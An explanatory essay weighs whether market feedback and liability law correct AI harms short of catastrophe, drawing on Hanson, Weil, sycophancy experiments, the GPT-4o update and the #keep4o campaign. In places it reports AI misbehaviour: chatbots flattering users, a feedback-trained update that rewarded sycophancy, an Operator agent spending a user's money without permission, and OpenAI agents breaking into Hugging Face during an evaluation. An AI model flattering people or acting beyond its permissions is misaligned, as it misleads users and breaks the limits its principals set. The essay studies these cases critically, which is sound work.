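# Whether markets and liability correct harms from advanced AI short of catastrophe

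## The claim that markets correct AI harms, and what it assumes

Companies that sell dangerous products tend to lose money because customers leave, rivals offer something safer, and injured people sue. Some economists and technologists expect the same pressures to deal with most of the harm from artificial intelligence, and many of them conclude that governments should not write special safety rules before the harm appears. Whether they are right depends on how those pressures work, which harms they reach, and what one thinks is owed to people hurt before the pressures take effect.

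The simplest case is a household robot that malfunctions and stabs its owner when he asks it to put a knife in the dishwasher. He can sue the manufacturer, or his family can if he dies, and they will buy a different brand next time. The example comes from *Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways*, a page on AISafety.info, which answers common questions about AI risk.

The manufacturer pays damages and legal fees, and it loses sales once people hear what happened. The lost sales are an example of market feedback, meaning changes in sales, use, ratings or price that follow from how a product affects people. If the two losses together exceed the cost of redesigning the robot's arm, the manufacturer has a financial reason to redesign it, even without goodwill. Competitors who see this have a reason to check their own robots' arms.

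### Who makes the claim

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for this view for years. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette, he calls the most likely future "lawful capitalism". In that future, many organisations would supply many AIs, change would be fast but mostly gradual, and law and competition would push suppliers to make AIs that behave lawfully and give customers what they want. Suppliers would test their systems in detail because testing is inexpensive and because they would be liable for any damage or embarrassment the systems cause. When an AI has the wrong goals, Hanson writes, "it is these organizations and their customers who mostly pay the price", so both have good reason to watch for trouble.

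A company has a stronger reason to prevent harm that it will pay for than harm that will fall on others. Hanson allows that competition sometimes leads firms to cheat customers in ways they cannot see, or to hurt everyone a little through things like pollution, but he calls such cases rare and gives no count of them. Where a failure might hurt outsiders more than the organisation responsible, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. His position is therefore some way from pure laissez-faire, because it relies on courts from the start.

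The claim rests on an analogy with companies. In *AI risk, again* (2023), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that large organisations are already "super-intelligences" compared with any one person, and that people mostly keep them under control. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he grants that coordination is hard, "but even so competition between orgs keeps them tolerable." Tolerable is a modest standard, and a reader who thinks companies have behaved badly will find the comparison less reassuring than Hanson does.

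Other economists share Hanson's view. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023), reproduced the core of his argument and called it "common sense throughout". John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution argued on a 2026 Cato Institute podcast, *AI Must We Act Now*, that economists start from a presumption that markets work, so anyone who wants regulation should first document a market failure and then show that the regulation would fix it. In his view, nobody has done so for AI. He expects people to fix problems as they arise, as happened with airline safety. In his essay *AI, Society, and Democracy*, he concedes that AI is not perfectly safe, but trusts competition, the rule of law, the media and universities to find and remedy problems as they occur.

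The airline comparison supports the claim that harms get corrected more strongly than the claim that markets correct them. In the United States, a public body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates why aircraft crash. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits the lessons from those investigations as one reason flying became so much safer. Airlines also had commercial reasons to care about crashes, but the government paid for the work of establishing what went wrong.

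Yann LeCun, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, put forward a version of the claim in which the correction happens before anyone buys the product. A commenter on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* repeats his remark that, at worst, engineers will fail to make the systems safe and will then not deploy them. This version assumes more of a developer (a company that trains an AI model) than the robot story does, because the developer must foresee the danger and give up the revenue without pressure from injured customers.

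### Where catastrophe begins

Everything after the stabbing in the robot story requires working people and institutions. The family has to find a lawyer, a court has to sit, and shops have to stock another brand. This is the reason for treating harm short of catastrophe separately. The phrase means harm, however large, that leaves the economy, the courts and the public able to respond. AISafety.info observes that customers cannot switch to a competing product if the first one has disassembled the military and the courts. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strong liability for AI developers, likewise wrote in an online comment that liability does little good when no one is alive to sue or be sued, or when the legal system has stopped functioning.

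Hanson thinks an AI is unlikely to escape its owners and overpower everyone, but in *Foom Liability* he proposes a way for the law to discourage owners from risking it. He reasons that for every such disaster there should be many near misses, in which an AI tries and fails, and that heavy penalties for near misses would give owners a reason to stay well clear of the disaster itself. He attaches the penalties to near misses because there must still be a court to impose them.

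Harm short of catastrophe can include individual deaths. In 2018 an Uber car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Her relatives sued, and Uber quickly settled on undisclosed terms, as Marchant (2020) recounts. Her death was harm short of catastrophe because the courts and the car market continued to work as before. The term describes how much capacity to respond is left, and doesn't imply that the loss to the woman and her family was small.

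Harms short of catastrophe vary enormously in scale. At the lower end, Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent, reportedly spent a user's money without permission. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report: The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) cites this as an early example of what agents can get wrong. Towards the upper end, Weil raises a scenario in the magazine Noema in which an AI system kills a million people. A large country that suffered this would very likely still have courts, markets and elections.

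Some harms short of catastrophe can weaken a country's ability to correct them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly and to resemble earlier technologies, list large social harms that they rank below catastrophe. These include job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality, mass surveillance, a declining free press and democratic backsliding. A country can survive any of these, but a weaker press uncovers fewer faults, and a less democratic government may be slower to let people sue a favoured company.

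### Who bears the cost

The argument's central economic idea is the externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. If the robot stabs its owner, the owner took part in the sale and might have paid extra for a safer model. A visiting plumber stabbed by the robot is a third party, a person harmed by a product they neither bought nor used, and so had no purchase to withhold.

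To internalise a cost is to bear one you would otherwise have imposed on others. A manufacturer that has to compensate the plumber will count his injury as an expense, like steel or wages, and will spend money to avoid it. Weil wants the law of civil wrongs to make AI companies do this. The summary of his talk in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes the aim as compelling AI companies to internalise the risks they generate by training and deploying advanced systems.

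How much of the cost of harm a company bears depends on the legal standard. Under negligence, a company is liable only for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson gives car accidents as an example of negligence, and dynamite and pet tigers as examples of strict liability. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It* that if your neighbour's tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour owes you compensation even if the cage was good.

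American lawyers often express reasonable care as a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the injury it would prevent (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

Suppose a $20 sensor would lower the chance that a robot ever causes a $1 million injury by 1 in 10,000. The sensor prevents $100 of expected loss, so a manufacturer that omits it is negligent. Suppose also that a risk of 1 in 100,000 remains with the sensor fitted, an expected loss of $10 per robot, and that no known fix costs less than $10. Under negligence, a manufacturer that fits the sensor owes nothing for the injuries that still occur, and the victims bear the cost. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for those injuries too. It will not buy a fix that costs more than $10, but it has a reason to keep looking for a cheaper one, and the robot's price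 rises to include the expected cost of the injuries.

Strict liability is appealing for new technology because a court can apply it without knowing what reasonable care would have been. For that reason, Hanson recommends it for AI accidents that resemble a loss of control, along with extra damages set by formula. But Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that a broad strict liability regime could raise the total cost of insurance by more than the added safety is worth to the people it is meant to protect.

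### What has to be true

The robot story works because it relies on several assumptions that hold for a kitchen stabbing but may not hold for other AI harms.

1. Someone notices the harm. Nobody overlooks a knife wound, but a person whom a chatbot has slowly talked into a bad decision may never know it. Hanson is optimistic here, and said in a 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, that he expected concrete signs of problems before it was too late. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects something nearer the opposite. In a passage that Hanson reproduces in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Christiano predicts that companies which pursue measurable profit with powerful AI will end up manipulating consumers, and that there may be no clear moment at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Hanson answers that economists have studied agents,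 people hired to act for others, at great length without finding that cleverer agents serve their employers worse. The answer is a fair one about intelligence. But he also lists what does make agents harder to manage, and hidden actions and poor information about results are both on the list. A user who cannot tell what a chatbot has done to his judgment suffers from exactly those.

2. Someone can trace the harm to its source. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. When a vehicle fails, people can usually tell that it failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. With social media, researchers still dispute which harms the products cause, and market forces, in the two authors' judgment, arguably fell short. They expect some uses of AI to resemble the first case and some the second. Some causes are also too remote for any court. A post of Weil's for LawAI, a legal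 research institute, gives the example of a developer that publishes details of its model, helps weaker rivals catch up and so frightens the leading companies into taking less care. No victim of the resulting accident could sensibly sue the company that published.

3. The people harmed can leave or sue. Third parties cannot leave, so for them everything rests on the courts, and legislatures have often closed the courts to people hurt by new technology. The policy writer Dean Ball, in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, lists American waivers or limits for the COVID vaccine, rocket launches, cell phone towers and social media. Software, he adds, has for the most part escaped liability altogether, although he sees this changing and thinks AI may finish the job.

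4. Safer alternatives exist. Hanson assumes that the best AIs in each area have many competitors of similar ability. If every brand of robot relies on the same faulty vision model, changing brands achieves nothing. Competitors can also pull the wrong way, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe how TikTok's success pressed its rivals to make their own feeds lean more heavily on recommendation algorithms.

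5. The developer can pay. Compensatory damages, the money a court awards to make good a victim's loss, deter a company only up to what the company owns or has insured. In Weil's scenario of a million deaths, any such award would bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance, and from that point on the Noema essay sees no financial reason for it to care whether the toll is one million or two. Lawyers call a defendant in this position judgment-proof. So a harm can leave society's courts in good order and still be far too large for them to correct by this route.

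6. Correction comes before the harm has spread. A manufacturer that has sold a few hundred robots can recall them. Narayanan and Kapoor name very rapid adoption as one thing that might let AI outrun regulators, and wrote in 2025 that they had not yet seen it in tasks where errors have serious consequences. Hanson's expectation of gradual change does the same work in his argument, because it allows for trial and error.

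7. The legal order keeps working. Hanson is more open about this than about anything else on the list. In an older post, *Prefer Law to Values*, he argued that people should worry less about whether future robots share human values than about whether robots and humans live under a law that both accept, since a robot that trades and keeps the peace is a good neighbour whatever it wants. The more capable the robots become, the more his case leans on their continuing to respect that law.

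Correction does not always need all seven. A customer who dislikes how a chatbot treats her can cancel her subscription without a court, a solvent developer or proof of causation, as long as she has a better alternative. A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi needs no rival taxi firm, but does need a working court and a defendant with money. Markets may still work when liability fails, and vice versa. But neither can correct a harm that nobody notices, and a harm that people notice but cannot connect with any product is nearly as hard to correct. So a dramatic accident may be easier for markets and courts to deal with than a mild harm spread over millions of people.

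### Correction and acceptability

If every assumption holds, the robots might stab forty people in their first year on sale, and then lawsuits and bad reviews would lead the manufacturer to redesign the arm, so that the robots never stab anyone again. Hanson's prediction that harms of this kind will be corrected would have come true. But that prediction is a factual claim, and its truth would not establish the moral claim that the harms people suffer in the meantime are acceptable.

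To judge the moral claim, we would want to know what the manufacturer had learned from its own tests, what it told buyers, and how many of the forty were visitors who had agreed to nothing. If it knew of the fault and calculated that the lawsuits would cost less than a six-month delay, most people would say that it wronged the forty, despite the later model's excellent safety record. The moral claim would then be false even though the factual claim was true.

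Aviation shows how easily an explanation of how safety improved can be confused with a justification for the early harms. A sign at the National Transportation Safety Board, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology, reads "From tragedy we draw knowledge to improve the safety of us all." That accurately describes how flying became safe. But the passengers in the early crashes did not benefit, and whether it was right to sell them tickets depends on what they knew and chose, and on how careful the airlines were by the standards of the day.

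One can also defend the moral claim without the factual one. Over 42,000 people died on American roads in 2021. The economist Caleb Fuller, in an article quoted by the blog post *Who's Liable for Accidents Caused by Autonomous Vehicles?*, argues that driverless cars would be an improvement if they reduced the toll to "only" 41,000, and that regulators who hold out for perfect safety would cause deaths. His argument doesn't require the cars to get any safer, since 41,000 deaths every year would still be fewer than the 2021 toll. But it ignores who dies, and some of the 41,000 might be people whom a human driver would not have hit.

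In *AI, Society, and Democracy*, Cochrane grants that AI will bring radical changes, "most for the better but not all". He expects institutions to remedy the problems as they occur, and ends by telling his readers to relax. A reader could accept this forecast and still worry that the remedy might come too late for her.

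## Whether customers punish harmful AI products

If people reliably stopped using AI products that harmed them, the market could correct much of the harm before any court got involved. Customers have punished makers of food, medicine and cars in this way, sometimes within weeks. Chatbots are a harder case because some of their harmful effects are pleasant at the time.

### How lost sales reward safety

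Buyers who think a product is dangerous avoid it or will only pay less for it, so its seller has a financial reason to make it safer even if nobody sues. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) make this point in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, where they argue that lawsuits over many widely sold products cost more than they are worth.

Sales can fall steeply after a product is linked to harm. In 1982 seven people died after taking contaminated capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, and the brand's market share dropped from 35% to 5%. In 1996 E. coli in juice from the American company Odwalla killed one person and made sixty others ill, and the company's juice sales fell by 90%. Audi's US sales fell by 69%, from 74,000 cars in 1985 to fewer than 23,000 in 1988, after reports that its cars accelerated without warning. Other drops were smaller, such as the toy maker Mattel's 19% loss of sales after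 it recalled toys tainted with lead.

After customers left Tylenol, its manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave out coupons for free Tylenol. Many customers returned, though not all, and by Christmas of the same year the brand's market share was back up to 24%.

Audi's case is odder because its cars may have had no defect. An American study later blamed the drivers, as Polinsky and Shavell mention in a footnote. They rightly take the case as evidence of how strongly beliefs about safety affect demand. But those beliefs can be wrong, so buyers can also keep buying a car that is defective.

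Customers also reward products they believe are safer. Volvo charges a premium for cars with a reputation for surviving crashes. Cirrus became the bestselling maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft partly because its planes carry a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft to the ground. In 2008, a year's supply of bottled water from a discount store cost over $400, against 51 cents for the same amount from the tap. People bought it because they thought it was purer, though Polinsky and Shavell allow that buyers may have exaggerated the difference.

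### A guard that nobody buys

Suppose a safety guard adds $25 to the cost of a chainsaw and reduces the owner's expected accident losses by $100. A buyer who understands this will pay the extra $25, since he comes out $75 ahead. A manufacturer that leaves the guard off will lose him to a competitor that includes it. Polinsky and Shavell use this example to show that if buyers knew everything, manufacturers would take every precaution worth more than it costs.

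Now suppose that buyers have never seen a chainsaw accident and think a guard will save them only $20. A plain saw sells for $200 and a guarded one for $225, so they buy the plain one. The guard would actually save them $100, so each buyer ends up $75 worse off than he could have been, and the manufacturer that fitted the guard loses a sale. With these numbers, buyers have to recognise at least a quarter of the guard's value before they will pay for it. The manufacturer could try to educate them, but advertising the injuries chainsaws cause may put people off buying chainsaws.

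Polinsky and Shavell write that buyers are likely to miss a product's risk when the harm is small, rare, concealed or hard to trace to the product, or when it appears many years after use. In such cases, they write, a firm's sales might fall only modestly, or not at all, when it injures its customers. Better information would help, but people have limited time to read it and don't always judge it well. Studies that Polinsky and Shavell cite found that people overestimated the danger of vaccinations and underestimated that of X-rays.

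They expect customers to be best informed about widely sold products. A fault in a popular car affects tens of thousands of people, so journalists want to cover it and regulators take an interest. A faulty space heater from a small local manufacturer would get a brief mention at most. They estimate that the ten largest American newspapers published about 2,800 articles on product safety in 2009. Large firms also have more sales to lose and tend to guard their reputations.

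By this reasoning, ChatGPT should face about as much market discipline as any product ever sold, because hundreds of millions of people use it and reporters write about it every day, except where its harms are small, delayed or hard to attribute. Polinsky and Shavell make that exception for popular products, and it covers much of what worries people about chatbots.

### What users reward in a chatbot

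The best-studied example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user regardless of merit. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common it is in eleven models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Human advisers had endorsed what the asker was doing in 39% of about 3,000 requests for personal advice. The models' rate on the same requests was on average 47 percentage points higher.

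The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where other users had judged that the poster did. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

The same team then ran two experiments, registering their hypotheses and methods in advance. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with hidden instructions to treat the person's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The researchers checked that the agreeable version endorsed people's actions about as often as ordinary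 commercial models do.

People who got the agreeable replies rated themselves 62% more in the right than the other group did in the imagined quarrels, and 25% more in the real ones. They were also 28% and 10% less willing, respectively, to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet in both experiments they rated the replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the model 6% to 9% more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

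Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment when they published the work in Science, bringing the total to 2,405 people. They told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its agreement swayed them just as much, so labeling advice as AI-written would probably not protect anyone from flattery. In the published results, participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality.

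A chatbot's willingness to tell people when they are wrong is harder to sell than the chainsaw guard. Buyers undervalued the guard but thought it was worth something, whereas many users experience this safety feature as a fault, and a developer could not sell it to them even if it cost nothing to add. The harm also closely fits Polinsky and Shavell's list. Each conversation does little damage at most. A friendship that cools months after someone failed to apologize could have cooled for many reasons, and a user who feels vindicated doesn't think he has suffered a loss.

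Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem of flattering chatbots, but their experiments support a weaker claim. The experiments compared a chatbot that took people's side with one that condemned them. They included no neutral version, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. People can be expected to prefer support to condemnation, and the experiments don't show whether they would also prefer a flattering chatbot to one that was frank and kind.

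Participants also gave their ratings straight after a single session, before they learned how the researchers had instructed the model. Someone who follows bad advice for six months might come to value candour, as people often do in their friends. Cheng and colleagues suggest in the earlier version of the paper that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy. These immediate ratings still matter a great deal, because developers collect them and use them to train the next model.

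### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company has a model write answers to many prompts, scores the answers with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

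OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process to back up their impression, and it sided with the users.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that people who tried this version were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought the version was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, and before the release had set up a channel on the company's messaging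 system to discuss the problem.

The update reached users on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, and complaints began at once. One user mockingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

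People who expect markets to correct AI harms can fairly claim this as an example. OpenAI made its product worse, customers objected, and within a week it withdrew the faulty version without a lawsuit or an order from a regulator. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

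But the correction came from complaints, not lost sales. Users had rated the flattering version higher and returned to it more often, and this market feedback had helped to create it. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving, which he called exit, or by protesting, which he called voice. OpenAI responded to voice, which depends on people noticing the problem. The April flattery was so obvious that users joked about it.

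The version OpenAI restored, from late March, still flattered users, though less. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, which included that one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept the March version because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. It remained the default into the summer. The two reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year. Nine went to hospital and three died. The count cannot show how much the chatbot contributed in each case, or how many of these people would have become ill anyway. But it suggests that the worst harm may have happened in long private conversations, where nobody else could see the replies and mock them.

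### What users did when the model was withdrawn

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the charity Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. On the available evidence, GPT-5 was the safer product, but some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend.

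Users campaigned to have GPT-4o back, and OpenAI gave in. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying subscribers had wanted more time to move their work over and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025. He told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and the accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

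OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. By then only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at around 100,000 people. The campaign to keep the model started again. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and used a language model to sort them by subject and argument.

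About 23,000 of the posts gave a reason for keeping the model. Of these, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship with it, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. Only 2.3% of all classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another company's chatbot. Anyone who posts under that hashtag probably wants GPT-4o kept, so the sample is little evidence about less devoted users. For the devoted ones, though, rival chatbots were poor substitutes. Wu points out that habits built with one model over many months may not transfer to another, which makes switching hard even when a rival is free.

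GPT-4o's retirement offers some evidence for both sides. Defenders of the market can point out that 99.9% of users had stopped choosing the model, and that OpenAI withdrew it despite protests from some of its most loyal customers. People also had reasons other than flattery to like the model. They used it for creative work, and some valued its patience or its grasp of context.

However, these customers organised to bring back a model that was less safe for people in distress, and they got it back for six months. OpenAI says that their feedback "directly shaped" two later models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with changes to personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The company changed course both when users complained about too much flattery in April 2025 and when some of them complained about too little warmth in August. Whether this responsiveness improves safety depends on what customers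 want.

There is little evidence on whether sycophancy has fallen since then. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, and OpenAI now tests for the problem before it releases a model. But Cheng and colleagues did their testing between March and August 2025, and their measurements have not been repeated on the models of 2026. OpenAI also continues to adjust ChatGPT's manner to users' tastes. It says in its release notes that the GPT‑5.3 Instant update "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. Flattery in ChatGPT has probably fallen from its peak in April 2025, but it is still unclear how far, and whether it has also fallen in other companies' chatbots.

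### Whether customers have left

ChatGPT's user numbers grew in 2025, with no drop comparable to the customer losses at Odwalla or Tylenol. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users at the time of the April update. By November, when the company faced five lawsuits over deaths, Hill and Valentino-DeVries put the figure at 800 million. Some people may have left in disgust or never signed up, but fast growth would hide them.

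The clearest case of users leaving came in 2026, over a military agreement rather than injuries. In late February the US Department of Defense blacklisted Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, because it refused to loosen its limits on military use. OpenAI then agreed to supply the department's classified systems instead. On 28 February the number of people in the United States deleting the ChatGPT app rose by 295%, according to Sensor Tower figures in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store rose by 775% the same day, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and by the following Monday Claude was the most downloaded app on American phones.

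Users can leave an AI company quickly when they want to. In this case the dispute was front-page news, it was clear which company had done what, and the alternative was free to download. It's hard to say how many people left, because a large percentage rise in daily deletions can still be a small number of people. eWeek's *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in US App Store Amid Pentagon AI Dispute* compared the cancellations with a total of nearly a billion ChatGPT users, and Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear. No chatbot had become more dangerous to its users that weekend, and people were punishing a decision they disapproved of rather than responding to harm they had noticed from a product.

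Business customers are easier to follow. Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and expense software, publishes the share of its American business customers that pay each AI company. The monthly figures below come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, *What drives AI adoption?* and *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*.

| Month | Paying OpenAI | Paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
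| December 2025 | 36.8% | 16.7% |
| January 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% |
| February 2026 | about 35% | 24.4% |
| March 2026 | 35.2% | 30.6% |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% |

Anthropic overtook OpenAI two months after the dispute, but the dispute may not be the reason. Anthropic was already growing fast, and OpenAI's share hardly moved in March, the first full month afterwards. The fall in April could partly reflect delayed protest, since a company may need time to end a contract, but it could equally have other causes. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* cites cost, outages and quality as reasons businesses switch.

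Much of Anthropic's earlier growth had come without taking customers from OpenAI. In January, about 79% of Anthropic's business customers on Ramp were also paying OpenAI, and each company was losing about 4% of its business customers a month. A firm that already pays two suppliers can drop one without much trouble, so the threat of exit is real, but customers don't seem to have used it much over safety. By August, Ramp's figures showed OpenAI gaining ground again (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*).

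Individual customers don't seem to feel trapped either, at least when the issue is money. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 69 people who paid for ChatGPT about what they would do if the price rose by a quarter. More than half said they would react, with about 20% switching to a competitor, 14% giving up AI tools altogether and 22% moving to a cheaper plan. The sample is small, and people don't always do what they tell a survey. Customers would also see a price rise on their next bill, whereas a user gets no such notice when a chatbot makes him more stubborn with his wife.

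A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a security evaluation. Business customers did not leave OpenAI in visible numbers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that Ramp's customers increased their usage-based spending on OpenAI's models by 2.1% in October over the previous month, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's. One month's growth doesn't show what OpenAI would have sold without the break-in, and some customers may have left before October. But most of the firms paying OpenAI had lost nothing in the attack, and Hugging Face, the victim, had no control over their spending.

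## What competition does to developers' spending on safety

Customers can only choose a safer AI product if some company has paid to make one. Safety work takes staff, computing power and time, and developers must decide how much of each to commit before customers see the result. Economic reasoning about competition leads to two opposite predictions about how much they will spend.

Competition can lead developers to spend more on safety or less. They may spend more because a developer whose model embarrasses its customers loses them to one whose model doesn't, so each tries to be a little safer than the others, much as Volvo did with cars. Hanson's "lawful capitalism" relies on this. But rivals may also cut safety work to release first. An early release brings users and revenue, while another month of testing mostly delays the release, so each developer tests less than it would without rivals.

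Both predictions assume that developers want profit. They differ over how much an accident costs the company responsible, and how much that company gains by being early to market.

### A developer and its competing customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the first prediction. One developer supplies a language model to several competing deployers, companies that build the model into a product or service. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot saves money, but it may give someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which hurts the agency's reputation. Tsoy's analysis covers ordinary errors of this kind, which become rarer with more training, but not catastrophes.

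The companies move in a fixed order:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency bargains with the developer over the fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and prices follow from demand.

An agency's cost of serving one customer is c = a + b/n^β. Here n is the amount of safety training behind its chatbot, b is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, and β is how quickly training reduces them. The term a covers running costs and any accident costs that training cannot remove.

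Suppose a is $10, b is $80 and β is ½. The cost per customer is then $18 with 100 training examples, $14 with 400, $12 with 1,600 and $11 with 6,400. Each added example costs the same but saves less than the one before, so an agency stops adding them when the next batch would cost more than it saves.

An agency's own examples are more useful to it than the developer's because they come from real travel bookings. With numbers of the kind Tsoy allows, 10,000 of the developer's general examples might help an agency only as much as 100 of its own, but the developer's examples help every agency.

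When a model causes an accident, only the agencies bear the losses, through damaged reputation or regulatory penalties. The developer gains from safety only because it can charge higher fees for a safer model.

Tsoy finds that competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profits. An agency that has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. If there are five agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means interchangeable), his formulas imply that $4 of every $7 an agency gains by cutting its costs comes out of the other four agencies' profits. The agency will therefore pay up to $7 for an improvement worth only $3 to the industry.

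That is too much safety from the shareholders' point of view, but customers also gain when costs fall, because prices fall too. With their gain included, the same improvement is worth $7.50, so the agencies spend slightly too little. If the agencies' services were nearly interchangeable, they would spend too much by this measure as well. Neither measure counts customers' injuries from accidents. Tsoy adds those only in an appendix and leaves out people who aren't customers altogether.

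The developer has a different problem, which is that it can't recover the full value of its safety work. Suppose $100 of extra safety training by the developer would save each of the five agencies $30 on its own training, or $150 in total. Each agency negotiates its fee separately, after the developer has already spent the money. If the developer has half the bargaining power, it recovers only $75, so it doesn't do the work, although the agencies would have shared the cost if they could have agreed on it beforehand. With ten agencies, it would recover $150 and do the work.

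Tsoy says only that the developer may spend too little on safety, because it can spend too much when it does all the safety training itself. In that case, each agency bargains as if it alone would go without the model while its rivals kept it, so the fees can reward the developer for more than the industry as a whole gains.

Even in this model, more competition can reduce safety. Adding agencies makes each one less profitable, so each has less reason to invest. With the numbers above, going from two agencies to five cuts the safety training behind each chatbot by about 22%, as long as the agencies still do some of it themselves.

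The model's most important result for the claim about markets is that nobody pays for extra safety training if b, the accident costs that training can reduce, is zero, however many agencies compete. Tsoy assumes that accidents cost deployers money and shows how competition then acts on that cost. The assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice. But experiments on sycophancy suggest that b could be zero or even negative for a chatbot that flatters its users, since people rated the flattering replies higher.

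The model also leaves out the race between developers to release first. In an appendix with several competing developers, their fees fall but their spending on safety stays the same, provided that deployers cannot easily switch between them. But even there, no company can gain by releasing a month early, and the second prediction is about that gain.

### The race to release first

In this example, two developers have similar models that are almost ready. Each can test for another three months or release now. The table shows their hypothetical profits in hundreds of millions of dollars, with developer A's first.

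| | B tests longer | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests longer** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **A releases early** | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

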